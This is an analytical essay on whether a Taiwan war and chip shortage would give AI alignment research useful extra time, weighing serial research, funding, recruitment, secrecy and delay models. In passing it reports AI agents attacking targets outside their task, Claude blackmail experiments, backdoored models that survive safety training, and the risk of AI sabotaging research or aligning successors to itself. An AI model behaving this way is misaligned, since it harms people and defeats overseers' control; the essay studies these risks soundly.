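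- AI due in 2.2 years arrives in 2.7, and the research finishes about ten weeks before it.
- AI due in 4 years arrives in 4.5, and the research would have finished anyway.

But the rescaling makes the problem ten times easier. If the longest piece still takes 25 years and AI is 3 years away, a half-year delay leaves researchers 21.5 years short instead of 22. Soares thought 25 years was fast for this kind of work. By his estimate, a chip shortage would be worth almost nothing, and only a halt of decades would be enough. So anyone who welcomes a delay of a year or two because it adds serial time must believe that the longest piece is short, or that someone has nearly finished it.

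Soares based his long estimate on the history of mathematics and physics. Einstein's general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry each seem to have needed one person to spend years reworking the basic concepts. He also thinks that fields often develop around slightly wrong ideas, until a generation trained in them finds better ones. If alignment needs three such rounds, five years won't be enough, however many people join.

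He does not think all alignment research is like this. Many people could study the thoughts of a finished AI system in parallel, if they had good enough tools for looking inside it. Working out what it means for a mind to have a goal is much more serial. He places most current research somewhere between the two.

The most serial alignment research also needs the fewest chips. A theorist could work at close to full speed through a shortage while capability research slowed down, which is the most favourable case for the idea that a shortage helps alignment. However, half a year is least likely to be enough for this kind of work.

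### Whether more researchers would help

Soares later added that alignment researchers do not "stack", meaning that four times as many skilled people don't finish the job in a quarter of the time. In his experience, each newcomer who can lead research sets off in a new direction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, John Wentworth and Vanessa Kosoy each had their own research programme, and he saw no sign that they were speeding one another up. Collaborators and support staff might double the speed of one such leader. He had also tried several ways to get a group of leaders to work in the same direction, and failed.

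If every direction takes 30 years to pay off, a hundred leaders finish no sooner than one would. Soares admits that some directions take longer than others, so more attempts help a little. If the times are spread evenly between 20 and 40 years, one leader needs 30 years on average. With four leaders, the quickest succeeds after 24 years on average, and having nineteen reduces that to 21 years.

If this is right, money is a poor substitute for time, and the field's growth since 2022 has produced less progress towards a solution than one would expect from the number of new researchers. According to one sympathetic reply, demanding new fields take 30 to 40 years to mature, because a younger generation has to grow up before anyone seriously criticises the founders.

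One objection is that Soares takes his examples from mathematics and theoretical physics, which may be the most serial of all human activities. Engineering often speeds up when a country assigns many more people to it, as countries do in wartime. His side answers that alignment is not an engineering problem yet, since nobody has a framework for engineers to build on. That was easier to accept in 2022 than it is now that AI agents have reduced ten measurable faults within days in experiments, although Soares could fairly say that those faults belong to the 900 person-years of work that people can divide among themselves.

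Researchers also can't easily tell in advance which problems are serial. A lot of parallel work might show that one of the 25-year pieces was the wrong question, or that someone had already solved it in another field. The model also assumes that alignment requires a complete theory. Researchers might instead develop practical methods that are good enough for the next AI system, use that system to improve the methods, and repeat. This works only if the methods stay ahead of capabilities at every step. A delay would therefore still help, but gradually instead of all at once.

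Using AIs as researchers would further change how much extra years are worth. In his work on how far research can run in parallel, Trammell gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do this in ten minutes, because improvements need several rounds of testing. Copies of one AI model also share the same biases. Trammell suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have needed longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr, who disagreed about it.

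On the other hand, AI copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and results at once, without the years of training a person needs. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time increase in how many researchers can usefully work together. He also thinks developers could eventually make teams of AI researchers more varied than human ones. So AI agents might combine their efforts much better than the people Soares described, but until developers make them more varied, they would mostly explore the same direction.

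AI systems may also think faster than people. A 25-year piece of serial research takes that long because a person has to do the thinking. An AI system that could think ten times as fast would need two and a half years, unless slow experiments held it up. A chip freeze would reduce the number of such agents a lab could run, but each would still think at the same speed, so serial work would lose less than work that needs thousands of agents. However, no AI system has yet done anything for alignment comparable to rebuilding algebraic geometry.

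### Learning from better models

Dario Amodei takes a nearly opposite view of where progress comes from. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that a pause made little sense when people first proposed one in 2023, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world or carry out serious deception, cheating or cyberattacks, so studying alignment on them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

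He now calls the current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for alignment. He changed his mind about slowing down for two reasons. AI has been building its own successors faster since about the summer of 2026, and in the Hugging Face incident a swarm of agents attacked targets unrelated to their task. He fears that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

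Recent experiments support part of this. Anthropic could study blackmail by Claude only once its models could handle an office assistant's email and decide for themselves what to do. A model that only chats shows no such behaviour for researchers to explain or remove. The same is true of research on how models work internally. Small image-recognition networks trained on handwritten digits learn features that people can't make sense of, while larger ones trained on ordinary photographs learn many that people can recognise.

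However, if the models of 2026 make those of 2023 look like bacteria, the models of 2028 may do the same to today's, and by this argument the best time to slow down is always a little later. Amodei also runs a company whose business is building the next model. He would presumably reply that today's systems already show the faults that matter, such as deception and attacks nobody asked for, so the harm from waiting for clearer examples now outweighs what researchers would learn from them. That seems right to me for the faults researchers have seen, but it hardly applies to faults that have not appeared yet.

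In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a stop or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", and he thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. But in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risks that small requires many years of slowdown, even allowing for the companies' plans, which he calls nebulous, to speed up safety research with AI. Both are estimating the difficulty of a problem that no one has solved. A chip shortage would probably cause a delay somewhat shorter than the year or two Amodei would like and far shorter than Lifland thinks necessary.

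### If models stopped improving

A hardware shortage would give researchers more time with each generation of models. It would also delay better models, from which researchers would learn more if Amodei is right. Better methods would still improve models during the shortage.

Suppose researchers can learn ten lessons from each generation, and each year they learn half of those that remain. If a new generation arrives every year, they learn five lessons from each before moving to the next. If the same generation stays at the frontier for three years, they learn five lessons in the first year, 2.5 in the second and 1.25 in the third. The two extra years add 3.75 lessons, fewer than the five they would learn in one year with a new generation.

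New lessons do become scarce, but the extra years let researchers learn almost nine tenths of what they can from that generation of models, instead of half, before they have to face the next one. How much the additional lessons help depends on whether they apply to later models. Training on Claude's constitution has carried over into production models, but safety training that was good enough for chatbots failed once models began to act on their own.

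Researchers may also run out of ideas before they solve a problem, as Chen and colleagues' agents seem to have done with sycophancy. More months of the same search would probably have added little, but a person with a new idea could have tested it on the same small model, which was still sycophantic.

Some things researchers could not learn during a freeze, however long it lasted. They can't use a model that doesn't recognise when it is being tested to find out how it would behave if it did. They also can't find out whether their oversight methods work on systems smarter than they are until they have something at least close to such a system. They can build stand-ins, for example by having a weak model supervise a stronger one, but they have to guess how far the results carry over.

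A real shortage would be less severe than a complete halt, since new models would still appear, only less often and with smaller improvements. Researchers might get more time with each model and still have a steady supply of new behaviour to study. I suspect the first extra year would be quite productive for people who study models, but the gains would shrink after that. Theorists wouldn't see this decline, because their work doesn't depend on new models.

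### Why late time may be worth more

The discussion so far treats all extra years as about equally valuable. Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez argued in November 2022 that an extra year just before very powerful AI arrives would be worth considerably more than an extra year when they were writing. The field grows, so a later delay gives time to more people, who also understand the problem better. Everyone in the field gets that time, including the few researchers whose work matters most. Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez thought these researchers might be 50 to 100 times as valuable as a typical one.

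Near the end, researchers would also have AI assistants and would know what kind of system they had to align. Larsen and colleagues found it plausible that a year of research with such assistants would be worth five to ten times as much as a year in 2022, provided that the assistants helped alignment more than capabilities or that someone could still buy time once the assistants existed. A general slowdown that makes AI take a year longer to build gives the field more time and more people, but it doesn't by itself give researchers a year with the assistants or the final design.

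*Slowing AI*, a later post on the same question, adds that labs can make proper trade-offs for safety only once the critical model exists. A company might accept a slower or more expensive model because it is safer, but it can't make that choice about a model it hasn't yet designed. The post also lists reasons outside the lab, such as increased government attention. It is less definite about how large the difference is, which depends on what people want the time for and whether they notice that the end is near.

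The five-to-ten figure was a guess made before any such assistants existed. Some now do, and they remove measurable faults cheaply and effectively but are poor at judging which research is worth doing. A year of delay starting in 2027 would therefore already have part of the value that Larsen and colleagues expected a year to have only near the end.

### A constant cut adds its time early

AI Futures Project has applied the argument to compute. If a rule cuts the share of compute that labs spend on capability research by a constant percentage, most of the extra time comes while AI is still relatively weak. The project thinks the extra time would be more valuable later, when going too fast is more dangerous and smarter AI systems could do more with the time, both in alignment research and in helping governments respond.

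Progress takes longer at the beginning. Suppose AI that fully automates coding is three years away, and the takeoff after it lasts 18 months. Suppose also that a cut in compute makes each stage 50% longer, and that a month during takeoff is worth five ordinary months, the low end of Larsen and colleagues' guess.

| | Normal length | Added by the cut | Value in ordinary months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before coding is fully automatic | 36 months | 18 months | 18 |
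| Takeoff period | 18 months | 9 months | 45 |
| Total | 54 months | 27 months | 63 |

Two thirds of the added months fall in the first stage, but they provide less than a third of the value. If all 27 months fell in the takeoff period, they would be worth 135 ordinary months, more than twice their value under the current split. The timing would not matter if a late month were worth the same as an early one.

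But the longer a chip shortage lasts, the further a lab falls behind its planned compute. A long shortage that continued into the takeoff period would therefore slow that period more than the run-up to it. A short one that ended before takeoff would add nearly all its time to the run-up.

Some rules do add time late in AI development. Amodei supports a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a lab may use a significantly better model to build the next one. Lifland estimates that this would delay AI that fully automates AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. About half of the total delay would therefore fall between the two milestones. By contrast, he estimates that postponing one large training run by six weeks while research continued would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks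 his model's estimate is slightly too low.

Saving the whole slowdown for the end is risky, too. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, compares it to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. The brakes may be weaker than expected, even if the driver knows exactly where the edge is. AI Futures Project sees a similar risk in waiting until AI has automated coding, because labs may have passed more dangerous milestones by the time everyone agrees that it has. Starting early would also set a precedent and give officials practice.

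A hardware shortage would slow AI development early, but nobody would have decided to slow it, so no government would have learned how to write, check or enforce a rule. The slowdown would at least not depend on people recognising the danger in time, which is the weakness of a plan to act late.

### A shock before, during or after the automation of AI research

If a one-year outage ended before AI took over most AI research, the takeoff period would begin about half a year later, allowing perhaps half a year of extra alignment work. Human researchers would do most of that work, on models like today's. Alignment research depends least on chips during this period, so the outage would slow it only a little.

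An early shock might also slow the takeoff after automated coding a little, unless new factories closed the chip gap first. Better methods would make up for some of the missing chips, so labs would reach automated coding with fewer chips than they would have had without the shock. If a 12-month outage delays progress by six to eight months, labs would reach any given level of capability with a chip stock four to six months behind in growth. If the stock doubles every six months, that means 37 to 50 percent fewer chips, and so fewer AIs to do the research that drives the takeoff.

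A shock during takeoff would add the most valuable months, but its effect on alignment research would be harder to predict. If AI agents were doing most of the work on both alignment and capabilities, the shortage would slow both, and any gain would have to come from things that take time however many agents there are. People would have longer to read what the agents had produced, long experiments could finish before the next model replaced the one under study, and legislatures could hold hearings and pass laws. These may well matter most at that stage, since human checking is likely to be scarce.

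A hardware shock during takeoff could bring the largest benefit, but it is also the most likely to do harm, because that is when labs would be most tempted to take chips from safety work.

After AI has automated AI research, a cut in chip deliveries would probably come too late to help alignment much, because labs could keep improving AI with the chips they already had. The cut would mostly slow the spread of AI through the rest of the economy. Extra time might also be hard to use, because AI Futures Project expects AI systems at some point to become able to sabotage research and align the next model to themselves. If that had already happened, more months of research by the same systems would not help.

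In late 2026 the world seems to be near the start of this process. The AI Futures Project team's median forecasts for fully automated coding range from 2027 to 2030, so a Taiwan crisis in the next few years could come shortly before takeoff or in the middle of it. Governments that choose to slow AI down can, at least in principle, time the slowdown to suit alignment research, but nobody would time a war for that purpose.

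The kind of slowdown also affects what labs can do later. According to *Slowing AI*, more expensive compute slows all labs roughly equally, whereas a temporary ban on the largest training runs lets smaller labs catch up. If the leading labs keep their lead, they can use it for safety work late in AI development. A Taiwan war would slow American and Chinese labs equally only if both lost about the same share of their chip supply.

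### What the time has to be spent on

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but is writing in a personal capacity, argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) that safe development requires developers to learn how to build each new level of capability safely, to judge how risky the next step is, and to hold back when it is too risky. A hardware shortage would hold developers back, but they would not learn from it how to build safely or judge risk.

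Delay also does harm if safe superintelligence would cure diseases and prevent other disasters, because people it could have saved die each year it is late, and another catastrophe might happen in the meantime. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that, judged only by the interests of people alive today, a delay of more than a few years is therefore rarely worth it. His argument depends on how fast a delay reduces the risk from AI, so even a 99 percent risk is no reason to wait if waiting would not lower it.

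Carlsmith gives more weight to future generations and is more favourable to delay. He puts the average person's chance of dying at 0.75 percent a year, and the chance of a non-AI catastrophe that destroys humanity's future at about 0.1 percent a year. Even if safe superintelligence removed both dangers, a year's delay would be worth it if it reduced the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks research could easily achieve this each year for several years, while the easiest discoveries remain, but perhaps not for decades.

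After a Taiwan war, alignment research might have to achieve more to justify a delay. The delay would add years just before superintelligence arrives, and those years would be more dangerous than usual if nuclear powers were still close to fighting. If the background risk were 1 percent a year instead of 0.1, alignment research would have to reduce the risk from AI by more than a percentage point each year to make up for it. That is still not a very demanding target if Amodei is right about what a year can achieve, but a year without alignment progress would clearly miss it.

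Carlsmith thinks people should use the extra time mainly for alignment research, most of it done by AI systems. Human researchers are few and slow, so relying on them alone could take a very long time if the problem is hard. But automated research needs a great deal of inference and access to capable models, and he says any scheme for restraining AI has to provide for both. Governments that slow AI down on purpose can cap capability research and leave the chips used for alignment research alone, whereas a hardware shortage limits both kinds of research.

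Yudkowsky and Soares think today's researchers are not capable enough to solve alignment, so they would instead use the time to make people smarter and have the enhanced people solve it. Carlsmith expects this to take more than a decade, because somebody has to develop the methods, the enhanced people have to come into being, and then they have to do the research at the speed of a human brain. A digital copy of a human brain could work faster, but he thinks that goal is still far off and cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work on it directly. A chip shortage of a year or two would end long before either project was finished.

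People could also use the time to prepare for advanced AI in other ways, above all by building institutions that could slow it down again. Larsen and Dean expect their cap on capability research to gain a year, which they think is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover by itself. They recommend that governments spend that year setting up a longer delay, which could make even a short one valuable.

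The longer slowdown would probably need China's cooperation. Lifland points out that America's lead is far shorter than the many years of slowdown he thinks necessary, and Amodei's plan also ends with an attempt at global coordination. Carlsmith argues that coordination may be less hopeless than it looks. Suppose the risk of extinction is 50 percent if your country rushes to superintelligence first, 60 percent if your rival does, and 10 percent if both go slowly. If you expect your rival to rush, you have good reason to rush too. But if you expect it to go slowly, rushing raises the risk to your own country from 10 to 50 percent, so going slowly can be the better choice even without an enforceable treaty.

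An agreement to go slowly would depend on what each side expects of the other. During a war over Taiwan, and probably for years afterwards, American and Chinese leaders would each have reason to expect the worst, so an agreement would be much harder to reach than before the shortage began.

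## What a war would do to safety researchers and their funding

Extra time helps alignment research only if people are still doing it. Few people do this research, and a government at war could hire all of them away from it for less than the price of a warship.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) gives rough estimates of the full-time staff at each organisation, based on team pages, LinkedIn and published work. They add up to about 600 people in technical AI safety and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. The technical group had been growing by about 21 percent a year. One commenter noticed that the paper's figures for past years keep rising as overlooked groups turn up, and suggested that the true current numbers are 50 to 100 percent higher, which would mean 900 to 1,200 technical researchers in 2025.

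Safety researchers at the labs are especially hard to count. The list gives Anthropic 40 technical safety staff, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, the Bloomberg columnist Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, counted roughly 373 people at those three labs and xAI, about 200 of them at OpenAI. The 373 make up only 3.4 percent of the four companies' staff. Labs employ about 15 percent of technical safety researchers on the list's figures, and about two fifths if Olson's figure is used instead.

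### Who pays them

Labs pay their own safety staff. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, has about 50 technical staff, more than any other organisation on the 2025 list. Many of the remaining groups depend on a few donors. The biggest is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose AI safety grants came to roughly $400 million in 2025, several times those of any other foundation. One of those grants, for $36.6 million, went to Redwood Research, which helped investigate OpenAI's models after they attacked Hugging Face, according to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Coefficient is also a main supporter of FAR.AI, another research group, which announced over $30 million in funding commitments in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

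Most of Coefficient's money so far has come from the Facebook fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. The next large donations should come from AI company shares. Anthropic went public in November 2026, and it has promised to give stock to a charitable fund and to match its employees' donations. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that these commitments and the employees' pledges were worth about $156 billion when the shares traded at $95, and $144 billion a few days later at $87.64. The seven founders have also pledged 80 percent of their shares, but the company's filing calls those pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

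Little of this money has reached anyone yet. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026), and charities for global health and animal welfare are also hoping for some of the money. If donors spent a tenth of the $144 billion each year and gave a twentieth of that to AI safety, the field would get $720 million a year. If Anthropic's shares fell by 80 percent, that amount would fall to $144 million.

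### What a war would do to the money

Bloomberg Economics (2026) estimates that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost the world $10.6 trillion in the first year, or 9.6 percent of its output. American output would fall by 6.6 percent. The model includes a jump in market uncertainty similar to the one after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The financial shock could be larger than that, because investors have bet heavily on AI and Taiwan makes the chips it runs on.

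Bloomberg Economics doesn't forecast AI companies' share prices, but Anthropic's would probably fall much further than the economy as a whole, because it depends on fast growth, which needs chips. The fall would be smaller for a lab with long chip leases at pre-war prices, since scarcity would let it charge more for each chip-hour.

Donations might fall before the shortage had slowed any AI research. *Scared Strait* describes a series of Taiwan crises that the think tank CSIS asked hedge funds, pension funds, banks and multinational companies to act out. Even after a collision between a Chinese and a Taiwanese fighter jet, some funds would start selling within hours. A lab would still have all its chips at that point, so a safety group could be cancelling job offers while capability research carried on at full speed.

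The field lost a major donor in November 2022, when the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX ended a fund that had committed well over $100 million to AI safety and other causes. Yet 25 of the roughly 70 technical organisations on the 2025 list were founded in the next two years. Other donors still had money, and ChatGPT, released the same month FTX collapsed, drew new people in. A war would hit Coefficient's donors, AI employees and the labs at the same time, and Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* points out that the expected wave of giving already depends on the valuations of two volatile companies.

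Still, the field is cheap to fund. A thousand researchers at $300,000 each, including overheads, cost $300 million a year. Donors with reserves outside AI shares could pay for that through a long crash, though they would be less likely to pay for growth.

### How earlier emergencies redirected research

American science in the Second World War is the largest example. Starting in 1940, the government set up two research agencies under the engineer Vannevar Bush, and they spent about half a billion dollars on contracts with universities and companies. The Radiation Laboratory at MIT, which developed radar, grew from a few dozen people to nearly 4,000 by 1945. That is several times the number of people who now work on technical AI safety.

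War work displaced basic research and teaching. In his 1945 report to the president, Bush estimated that the war had cost the country about 150,000 bachelor's degrees in science and technology, and that the shortfall in advanced degrees would reach about 17,000 by 1955, a decade after the fighting ended. But the economists Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat found that the places and technologies that received the most wartime research money went on to produce more patents for decades.

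A Taiwan war would probably divert a smaller share of scientists than the Second World War did. Bloomberg Economics considers a few months of fighting plausible, and the armed forces could buy AI from existing companies instead of building new laboratories. But the war would need people who understand machine learning, just as the Second World War needed the physicists whom Vannevar Bush's agencies recruited.

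COVID-19 drew scientists away from their usual subjects without conscription. About a third of the scientists surveyed for *Potentially long-lasting effects of the pandemic on scientists* worked on the disease in 2020. *The pandemic and changes in early career researchers' career prospects* reports a survey of about 800 early-career researchers in which 23 percent had switched to pandemic-related work. Other medical research suffered. *The impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on scientific research* cites a count of 1,200 clinical trials suspended by July 2020 and a fall in the number of papers on subjects other than COVID-19 in the top clinical journals.

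The loss was easy to miss at first because scientists published and submitted nearly as many papers in 2020 as in 2019, presumably by finishing work they had already begun. But the share who started no new projects rose from 9 to 27 percent. Those who worked on COVID-19 reported almost no fall in output, so the decline was concentrated among everyone else. Alignment papers could likewise keep appearing through the first year of a war while few people started new projects. The comparison probably overstates the danger, since lockdowns closed laboratories and schools, and most alignment researchers need only a computer and access to a model.

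People who change subject also tend to do less influential work. Ryan Hill, Yian Yin and colleagues call this the "pivot penalty". They studied about 26 million papers and measured how far each paper's references departed from its authors' recent work. About 7 percent of the papers that stayed closest were among the most-cited 5 percent in their field, compared with about 2 percent of those that moved furthest. COVID-19 papers attracted many citations, but the penalty applied to them too. *The rapid, massive growth of COVID-19 authors in the scientific literature* warns that many of the new authors may have lacked the right background.

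A safety researcher who moves from testing Claude for deception to testing a military agent for sabotage hardly changes subject, so the penalty for switching would be small. The researcher would be useful at once, which makes safety researchers attractive recruits. Their replacements might come from more distant fields and face a larger penalty. Short fellowships were expected to train at least 2,000 people in AI safety in 2026, so there would be plenty of applicants, but few of them could lead a research programme.

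Ukraine shows what happens to science in a country under attack. *The Effect of War on Ukrainian Research* (de Rassenfosse, Murovana and Uhlbach, 2023) surveyed more than 2,500 scientists who had worked there before the invasion of February 2022. By that autumn, 18.5 percent had fled abroad and 17.6 percent had left academia or stopped doing research. Those who stayed in research had less time for it. The country had lost about a fifth of its research capacity, and the paper estimates that it would have lost 7 percent of its scientists for good if the war had ended then.

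According to Chemistry World, scientists left at about the same rate as the general population, but de Rassenfosse and colleagues found that those who left were among the most active researchers. Many of them had only insecure contracts abroad, one of the team told Research Professional News (*Remaining researchers are leaving the profession in droves*). Kompanets, in *War is not a pandemic*, recalls trying to keep a laboratory going without power, heating or running water, then sending the last students away and closing it.

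This applies far more to researchers in Taiwan than to those in California or London. Bloomberg Economics assumes that neither the United States nor China strikes the other's homeland, in which case most alignment researchers would keep their electricity. Sabotage is a possible exception. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* suggests that a war in which leaders took AI seriously could include assassinations, and its author would rather not be in the San Francisco Bay Area, where much of the field works, during such a war.

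### Recruitment and visas

Armed forces would want safety researchers for their skill in breaking into AI models, guarding them against theft and noticing when an agent is misbehaving. Governments could start with their own institutes, whose staff they can reassign without recruiting anyone. The American and British institutes already struggle to keep their staff, according to Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, as reported by The Next Web. Non-profits would have to compete with defence contractors for people just as their donations were shrinking.

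The United States normally grants security clearances only to citizens, so a lab that moved its best models into a classified programme would shut out many of its staff. Figures for safety researchers are missing, but the Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* covers AI researchers in general, drawing on more than 10,000 people who published papers at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. Of these, 57 percent earned their first degree in China. About 30 researchers of Chinese origin worked in the United States for every American working in China.

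The flow of Chinese-educated researchers to the United States has already slowed. The share of Chinese-educated authors who work in China rose from 57 percent in 2022 to 69 percent in 2025, partly because of tighter American visa rules. A war could reduce the flow to almost nothing and cast suspicion on people who arrived years ago. But this would hurt American capability research as well as safety research, and perhaps more, since capability research employs many more people.

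Earlier investigations give some idea of the effect on researchers who stay. Starting in 2018, the US National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, investigated scientists' undisclosed links to China. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* compares American scientists who had worked with colleagues in China to others who had not. Citations to the first group's papers fell relative to the second's, both in the top 100 journals and in lesser ones. The data can't show whether the papers got worse or other scientists became reluctant to cite them.

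Alignment research has fewer such links to lose. The 2025 list includes only a few dozen people at Chinese safety organisations, although it probably misses many. These links matter mainly for diplomacy, because any agreement to slow AI down would need technical people on both sides who trust one another's measurements.

### Secrecy

Alignment research depends heavily on publication. Outsiders need a description of an experiment to repeat it on small open models, and a lab's permission to examine a frontier model. After the Hugging Face attack, Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and published what they found. In wartime, investigators would probably need security clearances, and the public might never learn of such an incident.

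American thinking about AI already leans this way. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick describe a debate full of analogies to the nuclear age, with proposals for an effort like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs in secret.

The Manhattan Project did take at least one catastrophic risk seriously. Its physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and calculated that it would not. They had a strong reason to get this right, because a mistake would have killed them too. Their written analysis stayed secret for decades, so almost nobody outside the project could check it. A secret AI project might also study its worst risks seriously but keep the analysis secret. Outside criticism would matter more in that case, because alignment researchers still disagree about basic questions and the insiders may be wrong, whereas the atmosphere calculation rested on well-understood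 physics.

Secrecy would also slow capability research. Labs learn from one another's papers and from staff who change jobs, and without these each lab would have to rediscover the others' methods. Secrecy would probably still slow safety research more, since labs already keep their most valuable capability findings to themselves and publish much of their alignment work.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

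In 2026 the American government punished Anthropic for setting conditions on military use of its models. The company had supplied Claude to the armed forces since June 2024 and was the first frontier lab to put its models on the government's classified networks. It asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon refused and designated the company a supply-chain risk, which it confirmed in a letter Anthropic received on 4 March. Anthropic called the designation unprecedented for an American company and said that no amount of intimidation would change its position.

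Outside lawyers told The Information that the law was meant for foreign companies and that Anthropic had a good chance of overturning the designation. In August a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation, under another law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. But in September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. That ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

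The designation did Anthropic limited commercial harm. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that it applied only where customers used Claude directly in Pentagon contracts. Fortune (2026) reported that by June the Pentagon had moved at least two thirds of its AI workflows to other companies' models. Five months later, investors valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion.

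In a war, the government would be in more of a hurry. It was able to drop Claude in 2026 because other companies had models available to replace it. If chips were short and Claude were the best model for some urgent task, officials would have more reason to force Anthropic to cooperate than to stop working with it.

Neither of Anthropic's two conditions concerns alignment research, so the dispute doesn't show that the Pentagon objects to safety work. The September ruling is more relevant to that question, because the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Alignment training is a way of influencing models, and Claude's constitution covers, among other things, when Claude should refuse. A wartime official who extended the court's reasoning could demand a version of Claude without that training, or insist on supervising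 the training. Other labs have also seen what happened to Anthropic when it set conditions, and may hesitate to tell a general that a system isn't safe enough to use.

### How a war might help safety work

A military at war would take capability researchers as well. Olson counts about 28 other employees for every safety researcher at the four labs. They include the engineers who run large data centres and build AI agents, and a military might want those engineers first. Alignment would gain ground only if the military took a larger share of capability staff than of safety staff, which seems quite possible in a war fought with cyberattacks and drones.

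The armed forces need dependable systems, so they could also fund safety work. Defence budgets can pay for more testing than all safety foundations combined, but how much this would help depends on what the military tested for.

| Wartime work | Bearing on misaligned AI |
|---|---|
| Recognising targets through smoke or camouflage | Almost none |
| Measuring how well models can attack computer networks | Shows how much damage a misaligned model could do, but not how to align it |
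| Protecting model weights from spies | Some, because the same barriers make it harder for a model to copy itself elsewhere |
| Making models follow orders | Some, though a model can obey every order it receives in testing and still have goals nobody intended |
| Finding hidden behaviour planted by an enemy | A good deal |
| Monitoring AI agents on military networks | A good deal |

Work on planted behaviour may be the most useful overlap between defence and safety research. An enemy who tampered with a model's training could make it act normally until it received a certain signal and then sabotage its task. A model that had developed harmful goals by accident might also behave well until it had an opportunity to act on them. Anthropic researchers built models with planted behaviour in 2024 and found that ordinary safety training often failed to remove it. A defence ministry afraid of Chinese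 tampering could put far more money and people into this problem than it gets now.

Tampering by an enemy has a culprit and happens at a particular time, so investigators can inspect data and suppliers, whereas accidental misalignment comes from the lab's own training. Officials looking for spies might also keep their best detection methods secret, and civilian labs would then train the next frontier models without them.

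Nobody has measured how much defence-funded testing helps with misalignment. As a rough guess, suppose a quarter of it does. If 30 percent of safety researchers moved to defence work, and the others lost a tenth of their time to funding trouble and new restrictions, the field would do about 70 percent of its normal alignment work:

70% × 0.9 + 30% × 0.25 = 70.5%

### How much disruption a delay can make up for

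Let *D* be the number of months by which a war delays dangerous AI. Let *W* be the number of months for which it disrupts safety work, and *f* the fraction of normal work that researchers still do in that time. The delay adds *D* months of work at the end, and the disruption removes (1 − *f*) × *W* months' worth. Safety research ends up ahead if

D > (1 − f) × W

or, put another way, if *f* is greater than 1 − *D*/*W*. If the disruption lasts no longer than the delay, safety gains at any *f* above zero. But the two needn't be equally long. A year without new chips might delay AI by only six months, while secrecy rules and visa limits could last for years. The table gives the smallest *f* at which safety breaks even.

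| Delay to dangerous AI | Disruption lasts 12 months | 24 months | 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 83% | 92% | 94% |
| 6 months | 50% | 75% | 83% |
| 12 months | 0% | 50% | 67% |
| 18 months | Ahead at any *f* | 25% | 50% |

With a six-month delay and *f* at 70 percent, safety research gains 2.4 months of work if the disruption lasts one year and loses 1.2 months if it lasts two. The top row is the worst case. A short blockade might hardly slow the leading labs but still crash the markets and start a rush into defence work.

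The gain in research time would be smaller if some researchers never returned. Suppose dangerous AI would have arrived in three years, and the war delays it by six months and disrupts safety work for one year. If 7 percent of researchers never came back, the share de Rassenfosse and colleagues estimated for Ukraine, the field would lose another 2.1 months of work over the 30 months after the disruption. That would cut the gain from 2.4 months to 0.3.

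The calculation so far holds the size of the field fixed, but its technical side has been growing by 21 percent a year. In the same three-year example, with no permanent losses, the break-even *f* would fall from 50 to 16 percent if the field kept growing during the war, because the six extra months would come at the end, when the field was largest. If hiring stopped for the year of disruption and then resumed at the old rate, the break-even would rise to 84 percent of the pre-war rate. This assumes that twice as many researchers do twice as much useful work, which Soares would dispute, so the gap between the two cases is probably smaller.

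Ukraine kept about 80 percent of its research capacity in the first months of the invasion. If American and British safety research kept the same share for a year, it would see a net gain in the fixed-size case and a small net loss if hiring had stopped. Foundations and labs could therefore do more for alignment by continuing to hire through the crash than by keeping all their current researchers out of defence work.

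## Putting a number on the time bought

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models two effects of delay that a count of extra research months leaves out: how much danger each month removes, and how much more time a longer takeoff gives dangerous systems to do harm. The takeoff period runs from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top experts at nearly all mental work. Gan designed the model to study regulation, but the same equations apply to a lab that stops receiving chips.

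### How the model works

A lab has an amount of compute *K*, which grows over time. It uses a share *x* for capability research, a share *s* for safety research and the rest for customers. Capability, *F*, runs from 0 at the start of the takeoff period to 1 at the end. It rises at the rate

F′ = φ(F) × (x × K)^ε

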